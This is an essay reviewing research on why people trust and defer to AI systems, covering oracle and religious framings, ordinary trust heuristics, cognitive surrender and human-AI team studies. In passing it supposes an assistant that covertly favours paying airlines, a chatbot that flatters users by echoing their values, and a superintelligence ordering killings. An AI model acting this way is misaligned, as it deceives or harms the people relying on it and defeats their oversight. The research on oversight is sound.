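The anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari suggest why people might treat a machine's answer as coming from a higher source. In Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), they argue that oracles have authority partly because nobody can see how they reach their answers. One of their examples is the Ram Shalaka, a Hindu oracle. The questioner thinks of a question and puts a finger on a random square in a 15-by-15 grid. A fixed counting rule then leads to a verse of scripture, which the questioner takes as the answer.

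Because chance picks the verse, and not a priest or relative, the answer seems disinterested. Chance also means that nobody can explain how the question led to the answer. People who believe that something superhuman made the connection have no reason to ask how the oracle works. Keane and Tewari see a similarity to chatbots, since even their designers cannot fully explain how a particular answer came about. A chatbot also seems to have no stake in the user's divorce, although the company that runs it may benefit from keeping the user talking.

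Opacity gives a source authority only if the questioner already thinks the source has access to something worth knowing. A roulette wheel is as random as the Ram Shalaka, but people do not use it to decide whom to marry. With the Ram Shalaka this belief comes from the scripture, and with a chatbot it could come from religion, advertising or a long run of good answers. Opacity then protects the belief, because users who cannot see the reasoning cannot spot its errors. If Keane and Tewari are right, showing people how a system reached an answer should reduce its authority even when the answer stays the same.

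Some people see chatbots as oracles that speak for a higher power, as the priestess at Delphi spoke for Apollo, rather than as gods themselves. Keen's *An AI Communion of Saints* (2026) recounts how the journalist Sam Kestenbaum met Americans who use ChatGPT to contact spirits. They regard it as a faster Ouija board and do not think it is alive. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) describes an analysis of 43 cases of AI-related delusion, including some in which users believed they were in touch with the universe or a higher power. Teaching such users how language models work might change little, since they could accept the explanation and still believe that a higher power was speaking through the model.

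### Prompts as prayers

Cheres and colleagues looked for religious ways of talking about AI on Reddit. They collected 2,051 posts and comments from six forums and used a language model to extract 7,857 religious or spiritual statements. They call the perception of AI as divine "GPTheology." They report that the discussions often compare prompts to prayers, careful prompt-writing to a ritual that works only with the right words, and inexplicable models to mysteries of faith.

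Cheres and colleagues searched for phrases including "worship AI" and "AI god", so the posts they found cannot show how common the comparison is. Other search phrases, such as "I ask AI for life advice", would fit someone who treats a chatbot like an advice column. Many of the examples they give are jokes, such as the user who stays polite so that the machines will spare them after the revolution. The description of ChatGPT as a kind of infallible oracle comes from a thread in which users worried about other people's trust in it. The posts do show that some people find the comparison with religion natural, and they include examples of behaviour that researchers could look for elsewhere.

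### Obedience to a superintelligence

Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, applies the argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds in almost every field. He pairs God's omnipotence with computing ability, omniscience with access to data, and omnipresence with the internet. He predicts that people will come to believe such a system is infallible and will give it more authority each time it succeeds, which will strengthen their belief. He expects that they will eventually obey it without question.

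Uyar imagines a system that has ended a world war and then names 100 people to kill for the good of future generations. Its supporters might reason, "If it decided this way, it knows something." He compares them to believers who accept that God punishes whole nations and still call God good.

Uyar argues this without presenting data, and nobody had built the kind of system he discusses. He also acknowledges that reactions to such a decision could vary widely.

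Much of the obedience Uyar describes would not require a concept of God. He points out that nobody double-checks a cheap calculator's multiplication, but people trust calculators because they give correct answers. The system in his story has likewise earned trust by ending a war. Religious habits would matter only afterwards, if people used that record to excuse a decision that should have made them doubt the system. Uyar may also overestimate how readily believers excuse God. The scale that Spatola and Urbanska adapted includes questions about anger and disappointment with God, which would be pointless if believers never felt either.

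### What to expect of overseers

If people do carry assumptions over from gods to AI, one mistake to expect from overseers is excusing its errors, much as the Azande excused their oracle's. A user can blame a wrong answer on a badly worded question, and Cheres and colleagues report that some users apologise to chatbots for poor queries. The excuse is tempting because it is often true. Suppose a system gets 4 of 20 answers wrong, and the user notices all 4 but discounts 3 as badly worded questions. That leaves 1 wrong answer out of 17, so the user puts the error rate at about 6% when it is really 20%. An overseer can test the excuse by rewording the question and recording whether the answer improves.

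A user who decides that a strange answer contains wisdom people do not yet understand has no such test. As systems improve, such users will be right more often, and it will become harder to tell when they are wrong.

An overseer who assumes goodwill is also likely to overlook bad motives. If the travel assistant favoured airlines that pay for access, such an overseer would check that the flights exist but never ask why the same airline keeps coming up. Someone who sees AI as a tool would miss this too, because tools have no motives. To distinguish the two, a researcher could tell people that the assistant's makers earn a commission. Those who see it as a tool would probably start checking for bias, while those who see it as godlike would probably still assume that it recommends what is best for them.

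The view also predicts that users will find their own values in AI systems, as believers find theirs in God. In a 2023 article on "godbots", chatbots that speak in the voice of a deity or give moral advice, Keane and the law professor Scott Shapiro wrote that AI reflects what people have put on the web. That material mixes many people's values, so a user who finds only their own has either read them into the answer or received an answer that the system adjusted to please them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adapting the method Epley and colleagues used with God. They would change people's opinions with a persuasive essay and then ask them what an AI system would say about the issue. If people's estimates also shifted before they had consulted the system, they would be projecting.

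Finding out which topics people trust AI on most would be an especially good test of this view. People think of gods as knowing above all about human conduct, so if they understand AI in the same way, they should trust it most on moral and personal questions. If they trust it because it has been right before, they should trust it most on arithmetic or code, where they can check its answers. The evidence is mixed. Jackson and colleagues note that people generally dislike machines making moral decisions. Yet Ask Delphi, a website that gave moral verdicts, received 3 million queries within a few weeks in 2021, according to Keane and Tewari. One question they quote, about "Exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child", suggests that many of those visitors may have been playing.

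If people use the idea of a god to understand AI because AI is unfamiliar, we would expect new users to excuse more errors than people who have worked with the same system for a year.

### Does likeness show a cause?

Ideas of gods and of AI could be alike without either coming from the other, just as sharks and dolphins developed similar shapes independently because both have to swim fast. AI systems lack bodies and answer at any hour, so people who describe them this way may simply be right.

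Stories could also have shaped people's ideas of both gods and AI. Spatola and Urbanska say that most people learned about AI from films and television, and Cheres and colleagues list films that cast AI in godlike roles, including *The Matrix*. A student who had seen a few of these might recognise religious words faster after the word "robot" without having applied a concept of God to a real machine. Alternatively, people may imagine both divine and artificial minds by starting with a human mind and removing the body.

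To show that people's ideas about God shape their ideas about AI, researchers would have to change how people think about God and see whether their view of AI changes too. Some have tried this by prompting people to think about God first. Researchers could also compare groups that conceive of God differently. The iTaukei Christians of Fiji attribute much more experience to God than North Americans do, so if they apply the same concept to AI, they should also attribute more experience to chatbots.

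If such tests failed, they would count only against the claim that people borrow from their own idea of God. People might still think about gods and AI with the same general habits for imagining minds without bodies, and those habits could lead them to excuse errors in both. For example, if radiologists borrow from their own idea of God, how they check an AI system's flags on a scan should vary with their religion. If they share only the general habits, religion should make no difference, and any of them might explain away a bleed the system missed.

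## The view that ordinary habits of judgement are enough to explain it

A radiologist may accept a clean result from the software without thinking about its mind, because the software has been right all month, its report reads well, and thirty more scans are waiting. If ordinary habits like these are enough to explain why people trust AI systems, we don't need to assume that people think the systems have godlike minds.

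Part of this view's appeal is its simplicity. Even before AI existed, people inferred one skill from another, expected instruments to be exact, believed fluent speakers and skipped tedious checks. If these habits predict how people treat AI systems, researchers have no reason to add a religious habit to the explanation until they find behaviour that the ordinary habits don't explain.

### Judging machines by human standards

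People's hard skills usually rest on easier ones, so it is sensible to infer that someone who has the hard skill also has the easy one. Anyone who can solve calculus problems, for example, can almost certainly add. This inference can fail with AI systems. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) mention in *Human Learning about AI* that ChatGPT passed a business-school course but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

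People may apply human standards to chatbots partly because chatbots hold conversations. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one-year-olds watched an adult talk to a furry box that beeped back in turn. When the box then turned, the infants looked where it was facing, as they would with a person. Turn-taking was enough to make the box seem like an agent to infants who presumably had no concept of God.

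In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so they did not assume that a model good at one thing was good at everything.

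Some of the inferences people made were wrong. After seeing a model work out an economic quantity, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2, a large model of the time, got the arithmetic wrong. Vafa and colleagues also trained a program to predict how people revise their expectations of a model, and used it to compare eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight when mistakes mattered little and worst when people would use a model only if they were 99% sure of it, although the differences at that level were small. A stronger model can apparently lead people to expect too much of it. All eight models are now long out of date and newer ones may not make the same mistakes, but people may still generalise in the same way.

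Dreyfuss and Raux tested the habit more directly with 414 school mathematics problems. The version of ChatGPT then available solved 82% of them, and the average person solved 67%. Whether ChatGPT solved a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it, but the 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's performance still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, these participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success by about 3 points. Another 222 participants, who predicted the performance of a randomly chosen person, lowered their estimate by 6.5 points.

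This result fits poorly with the view that people understand AI much as they understand gods. An all-knowing mind would not find hard problems harder than easy ones, but these participants expected ChatGPT to find them harder. They seem to have started from how they judge people and applied about half of it.

In a further experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI system, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI system did much better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI system. Of the 59 participants who saw a system that had a name and typed out its answers, 34% ended up giving it every problem, and 55% found the best policy. Of the 58 who saw the same system presented as a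 "black box" with no humanlike features, 15% ended up giving it every problem, and 73% found the best policy.

Keane and Tewari argued that people defer to oracles partly because they cannot see how oracles work. The black box was at least as mysterious as the named system, but people overused it less. The groups were small, but the result suggests that humanlike presentation, rather than mystery, led people to overrate the system on easy problems.

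People also use human standards to guess what an AI system would choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the decisions GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to people's actual choices than to GPT-4o's. Users may find their own values in AI systems, as believers do in God, because they assume that a machine trained to talk like a person also chooses like one. However, the experiment compared averages, so it does not show that individuals project their personal opinions.

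### Expecting machines to be exact and impartial

People can draw on their beliefs about machines to conclude that an AI system is better than a human, which human standards alone would not lead anyone to think. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls one such belief the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, secure and trustworthy than people.

Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the rule in *Machine Heuristic* (2019). They had 160 participants look for a plane ticket with the help of a chat agent, presented as either a human or a machine, which then asked for their credit card details. Participants were more willing to give these to the machine. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* adds that the preference was much stronger among people who believed in the rule, and that people who did not believe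 in it treated both agents alike.

People who say machines are trustworthy predictably go on to trust one. The experiment shows that the belief affects what people are willing to do. It does not show where the belief comes from, but it does suggest an ordinary source for the assumption that AI means well. Sundar thinks people trust the machine because machines do not gossip or try to take their money. Such people assume that the machine has no motives, not that it is kind. Sundar also points out that the people who run the machine may well want the money.

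*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports a January 2023 experiment in which 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Participants who never learned the true scores estimated that another person would score 0.8 points higher than they did, and an AI system 3 points higher. They also expected the AI system's performance to vary less from one topic to another.

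Other participants saw the real scores after each set, and most of the change in their estimates came within the first four to six sets. After fifteen rounds of this clear feedback, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above people who had done equally well. This is a small bias, equal to one question in twenty.

A stronger claim than Sundar's rule is that people expect automation to be almost perfect, which is closer to believing that a system never errs. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues developed this idea around 2000, in research on automated aids for spotting camouflaged soldiers. It concerns machines in general, so it would apply to a metal detector as much as to a chatbot.

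### Believing text that sounds right

Chatbots give reasons for their answers, and readers judge an answer partly by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which users usually don't see.

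One way to score such estimates is to pick a right answer and a wrong one at random and check whether the right one received the higher estimate. Random guessing would succeed half the time. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for the estimates of people who read the standard explanations. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that the explanations left out.

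Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong. For one model, the long explanations were typically 115 words and the short ones 34. Readers were least confident when the model gave no reasons and only stated how sure it was. In ordinary life a long explanation is some evidence of knowledge, because people who don't know a subject soon run out of things to say, but language models can write at any length about anything.

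Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only about 50% to 63% right. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to judge the answers themselves. People would look less overconfident with easier questions or in their own field. But overseers often work under these conditions, judging doubtful answers on subjects they do not know well.

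A system's stated confidence helps readers only if it is accurate. In the Steyvers experiments, people sensibly lowered their estimates when an answer began with "I am not sure". But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models, like people, are too sure of themselves on average, especially on hard tasks, so a reader who takes their stated confidence at face value will be too sure as well.

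Written-out reasoning may strengthen the impression that a system understands, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that people defer to the system only if they also think it knows more than they do. For example, people accept that strangers have minds, but few would ask a stranger to calculate a drug dose. The paper reports no new experiment to support its argument.

According to the paper, AI systems get credit for the strengths of both machines and people, because people already think of machines as objective and free of human error, and a chatbot also appears to understand and reason as a person does. A mind that combined a person's understanding with a calculator's accuracy would already be superhuman, and everyone is familiar with both. This is probably the best reply to the claim that only religion could supply the idea of a superhuman mind.

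### Accepting an answer to save effort

People can also accept an AI system's answers without thinking highly of it, because checking takes work. Suppose a check takes five minutes and the system is wrong once in fifty answers. Someone who checks everything will spend more than four hours for each error they find. Many people would stop checking, whether or not they admired the system.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the extreme form of this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own judgement. They distinguish it from handing a chosen task to a tool such as a calculator. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar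 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants could ask a chatbot for help, and did on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The drop matters more, because it means bad advice displaced correct answers people would have reached alone. Across the three experiments, people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

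If people accept wrong answers to save effort, paying them to be right should make them accept fewer. In the third experiment, with 450 people, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was correct. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the rate of rejecting faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%. Money alone should change little for someone who believes the chatbot is infallible, since copying its answers would seem the best way to win the bonus. The increase therefore suggests many people could have caught the errors but had not tried.

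However, the same people received both the money and the feedback, and the feedback showed them that the chatbot made mistakes. Some may have rejected more advice because they had learned to distrust the chatbot, not because they were trying harder. Effort also doesn't fully explain surrender, which was more common among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike features cause surrender.

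Having an answer at hand may also keep people from noticing that they need to check. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The researchers chose questions that the AI system almost always got wrong, and acknowledge that people might react differently to a system that is usually right. With such a system, answering would often be better than saying "I don't know".

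### What seeing AI as magical means

In 2025 Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported that, in data from several countries and six further studies, people who knew less about AI were usually keener to use it. These people were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to require human qualities. This result seems to favour the religious view.

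Someone who thinks people understand AI much as they understand gods would expect people who know little about AI to feel the most awe at it. Awe is a religious emotion, and these people have the most reason to borrow a familiar idea of a superior mind.

People can feel awe at a card trick without worshipping the conjuror. The trick amazes them because they know what people can normally do and cannot see how this person did more. Tully and colleagues found that the link between knowing little about AI and being keen on it was weaker for tasks that do not seem to require human qualities. This fits the ordinary explanation well, because a machine-written poem astonishes people only if they judge it by what they expect machines and people to do.

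The finding is also weaker evidence about trust than it first appears. People who knew less about AI were keener to use it, but differences in how capable or ethical people thought it was did not explain this. A person can want to use something that seems magical without believing that it is always right, just as people read horoscopes for fun. To link this sense of magic to poor oversight, researchers would have to show that people who find AI magical also check it less or excuse more of its errors.

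Both explanations suggest that awe should fade as people learn how AI works, but this knowledge may not improve their judgement. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, describes two experiments in which about 500 people solved problems. Those who used ChatGPT did better but overestimated how well they had done. One of the researchers, Robin Welsch, suspects that AI literacy is often too technical to help people work well with these systems.

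Expecting to find a mind could also make people sense one. Reinecke and colleagues, who apply the theory of hyperactive agency detection to chatbots, describe an experiment in which people searched an empty virtual forest for other beings. Those who expected a 95% chance of meeting someone reported more encounters than those who expected a 5% chance. Mist also increased false sightings, but expectation mattered more. Someone who has heard that chatbots are thinking beings may likewise be more inclined to see a mind in one. Those expectations could come from a sermon, a film or an advertisement, so the experiment favours neither view.

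### What happens after a visible error

A clear mistake by the system is a better test, because its effect on trust should depend on why a person trusts the system. One user might be 90% sure that a system never errs, but think that if it does err, it gets a fifth of its answers wrong. This user expects an error rate of 2%, as does a colleague who has counted 2 errors in 100 answers. Then both see the system make a mistake on its next answer. The first user now knows that the system can err, and so expects an error rate of 20%. The colleague has counted 3 errors in 101 answers and expects about 3%. A devotee who blames the mistake on a badly worded question does not change their estimate at all.

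After a visible error, people who expected an AI system to be perfect should lose their trust in it, while people whose trust is based on experience should trust it a little less. Trust of a religious kind should survive because the believer explains the error away.

Older research on automation found that trust nearly collapsed after people saw a machine make errors. Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2003 that students at first considered an automated aid reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Later research on algorithm aversion found that people abandon simple algorithms after minor mistakes and judge them more harshly than they judge human advisers. *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust* describes two experiments with an aid for detecting targets, and its title gives the main result. If people judge machines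 by human standards, a mistake that any human would avoid is especially damaging to trust.

Dreyfuss and Raux found the same with a chatbot called Dewey, which answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had given a useless answer. Some answers were understandable misreadings and others were bizarre. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might be told where in the car to put it, or might be told about baby food. Beliefs about Dewey's performance fell 80% more after the bizarre errors, although parents had rated both kinds equally useless. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw bizarre errors chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

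A believer has the most room to suspect hidden wisdom when an answer is strange, and these parents did not suspect it. But they were reading other people's conversations with a chatbot they had no attachment to, whereas the Azande who excused a failed oracle had relied on oracles all their lives. A fair test of the religious prediction would need to study people who already trust a system deeply.

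*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a gradual decline in reliance. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at that success rate |
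|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the reward multiplied by the share of tries that had succeeded. Bids fell by 6 cents between the top and bottom rows, while the value of a try fell by 20 cents, so people responded too little to the extra errors. They also bid about the same whether the errors were on easy diagrams or hard ones, which conflicts with the results for target detection and for Dewey.

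Every participant had seen at least one error, so this result may not count against a collapse. The people who saw only one error bid well below what the tool's record justified, so trust could have collapsed at the first mistake without the experiment showing it. Participants' dislike of gambling, or doubts about their ability to write a good prompt, would also have lowered the bids. A group that saw no errors would help settle this.

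Some people explain away AI systems' errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a study in which an AI system's explanation contradicted established medical facts, and some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". Someone might say much the same about a god, but a junior doctor might also say it about a famous consultant, and the paper itself compares this kind of deference to trust in an expert.

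People may keep trusting even a simple machine if they have an excuse for its errors. In Dzindolet's experiments, trust in an automated aid held up better when the researchers told people why it might err, even when the aid did not deserve that trust. The technical explanation preserved trust in the aid, much as blaming witchcraft or a broken taboo preserved the Azande's trust in their oracles. Chatbot users have more excuses available because they can also blame the wording of their questions. The collapse of trust seen with older aids may therefore be less common with chatbots, for reasons unrelated to religion.

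People may keep trusting an AI system after an error without thinking of it as a god. They may have missed the error, found checking too much trouble, or remembered a long record of good answers. Researchers would learn more by showing experienced users a clear mistake, asking them to explain it, and then ruling out their explanation. If a user blames the wording, for example, an expert could reword the question and get the same wrong answer. A user who was making an ordinary excuse should then raise their estimate of the error rate, whereas one who sees the system as godlike should find another excuse. The researchers should repeat the test with a human expert in place of the AI system, making the same mistakes. If people excuse the system no more than they excuse the expert, ordinary deference is enough to explain their behaviour.

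## The view that much deference to AI is justified

The third view holds that much of the deference that worries people is a sensible response to systems that are right more often than their users. Someone may trust an AI system because it writes fluently or reminds them of a god, and still be right to trust it, because their reasons for trusting it don't determine whether it deserves trust.

Even the research on cognitive surrender gives this view some support. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot raised people's scores by 25 points when it was right and lowered them by 15 points when it was wrong. If those effects do not depend on how accurate the chatbot is, having it raises the average score when it is right more than 37.5% of the time. Most chatbots people use today are right more often than that on most of the questions people ask them.

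### How far people underestimated AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

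Mathematics surprised people the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

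In 2024, anyone who expected AI to have its current abilities within two years would have seemed to be taking a machine's superhuman powers on faith. In parts of mathematics, the belief that AI has such powers is now accurate, so it is no longer a case of attributing a godlike mind to AI.

This record supports everyday deference less than it seems to. Todd scored forecasts of AI progress, and a person can underestimate next year's systems while overrating the answers today's systems give. Mathematical proofs are also unusual because a machine can check them. A mathematician who runs an AI's proof through Lean relies on Lean and doesn't need to trust the AI. No comparable program exists for checking advice about a divorce settlement or a rash.

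### People who turn down good advice

Before chatbots, researchers worried more about people trusting machines too little than too much. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than human judges. A 2000 review of 136 studies found that the formulas were 10% more accurate on average, but people kept choosing human judges.

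*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined why people avoid algorithms. In the first study, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Before the paid round, some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Others made 15 forecasts of their own, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus.

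The model was the better choice in all five studies. Human errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task, and 90% to 97% larger in a task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. In three of the four studies that could test this, the drop was significant even among people who had mostly just watched the model beat a human over the 15 forecasts. Seeing a human make larger mistakes had little effect on their confidence in the human.

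Inflated expectations may partly explain this aversion. In the airline task, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 US states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Expecting near perfection can therefore lead people to overrate a system and then underuse it after seeing an ordinary error. Disappointment cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people who had seen the model's errors still expected far too many perfect forecasts.

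Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithms' advice to other people's before they have seen an algorithm fail. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The true weight was 164 pounds. Participants who were told the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those told it came from other people. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so both groups should have moved much more than halfway towards it.

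In another of their experiments, 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on a statistical model rather than on another participant, and 66% preferred the model to themselves. People's confidence in their own judgement seems to explain part of what looks like distrust of machines.

Overseers are often experts, and expertise can make a person a worse judge of when to defer. In one experiment, 70 national security professionals gave all advice less weight than 301 members of the public did, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The comparison rests on only three forecasts, including one about Brexit.

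Later studies found no general leaning either way. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided between choosing a human and choosing an algorithm. Many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, and many others kept their original choice. National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025) describes a large MIT review of such studies. People readily turned to AI to forecast share prices, but often preferred a human for other decisions even when the AI performed better. The researchers attribute the difference to how capable the AI seems and whether people think the decision calls for personal treatment. For example, a patient may want a doctor who knows them, even if the AI makes fewer errors.

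### Replacing your own judgement or adding to it

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for you if it is in a much better position than you are to know about some subject. The philosopher Rico Hauswald has argued that AI systems could be such authorities. Some accounts require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons. Hauswald's account instead requires it to be better placed to provide reliable knowledge, and a machine might meet that requirement without believing anything.

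On one view, if an AI system is an authority, its answer should replace your own reasons entirely. Lange (2025) calls this view AI preemptionism in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski developed the main argument for it with human authorities in mind. If you always adopt the answer of a source that is more reliable than you are, you become as reliable as the source. If you mix in your own judgement, you will sometimes depart from the source, and on average those departures will make you less accurate.

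Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and a reviewer is right 80% of the time. If the reviewer replaces a random tenth of the system's answers with their own, the result is right in 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5% of cases. That is 15 more mistakes per thousand answers than the system would make alone.

Reviewers override the answers they doubt, so whether overriding helps depends partly on how well their doubts pick out errors. Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong. The reviewer picks 100 that look doubtful and, with the usual 80% accuracy, gets 80 of them right. This improves on the system only if more than 20 of its 50 errors are among those 100, since otherwise it would have got at least 80 right itself. The reviewer's selection must therefore contain more than four times as many errors as a random one, which would contain about 5. If it contains 30, overall accuracy rises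 from 95% to 96%. The reviewer's accuracy on these 100 may also be below 80%, because cases that look doubtful may be hard for people too.

Lange prefers to treat the system's answer as strong evidence, to be weighed with everything else people know. The difference matters when several people disagree with the system. Suppose there is no prior reason to favour either answer to a yes-or-no question, and everyone's errors are independent. If the system answers yes, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour. If one reviewer then answers no, which counts 4 to 1 against, the odds fall to 19 to 4, or an 83% chance that the answer is yes. The reviewer should still go with the system, but the drop from 95% to 83% might justify another scan.

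If three such reviewers all say no, their combined evidence is 64 to 1 against the system's answer, and the chance that the system is right falls to 23%. Someone who had replaced their own reasons with the system's answer would have missed this. A preemptionist could reply that three reviewers who agree amount to a rival authority. But someone has to ask the reviewers and take their answers seriously to know that.

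Lange proposes four grounds for withholding deference:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- the user has information that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user should defer. In practice this is close to replacement with exceptions, and it works only if users notice when an exception applies. Someone who believes that a system knows everything relevant will never use the last exception. Lange warns that a good track record encourages this belief, because users assume the system has already taken their reasons into account.

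He also worries that people who always replace their own reasons with an AI's verdict have no grounds for that verdict, and may gradually lose the skill to notice a bad one. Continuing to weigh their own reasons would slow that loss, but each answer would take much more work.

Lange's conditions for deferring to an AI system are sustained accuracy in a defined area, continuing checks, and some way for users to tell when not to defer. Few systems met these conditions in 2025, though he thinks some medical imaging systems come close. AI has become far more capable since then, but an AI proof in number theory is not evidence that anyone has validated the software in a particular hospital.

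Some philosophers reject the idea of an artificial authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high accuracy does not give a system genuine expertise, and Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that an authority must be something that can be held accountable. These objections leave the practical question of whether to defer to AI mostly open, since people sensibly rely on thermometers without regarding them as experts. Accountability still matters, because it gives people a reason for trust that past accuracy alone does not. Patients, for example, can trust a doctor partly because careless diagnoses can cost the doctor their licence.

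### When people and AI do better together

The 95% and 80% in the example are invented. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected real comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages, expressed in standard deviations.

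| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the human | −0.54 |

AI improved people's performance, but on average people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the human made the final decision.

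One team of researchers ran the same experiment with several tasks, and in two of them the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so accepting all its answers would have lowered their accuracy by 17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. If so, reviewers are most likely to override the AI wrongly when it is much better than they are at the task, which is also when overriding it can reduce accuracy the most.

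The experiments mostly used older software that sorted things into categories, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the results may not apply to current systems. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same with generative AI. Their new review covers 420 papers, and AI agents search for the papers, read them and extract the data. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that had also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have misread some of the others.

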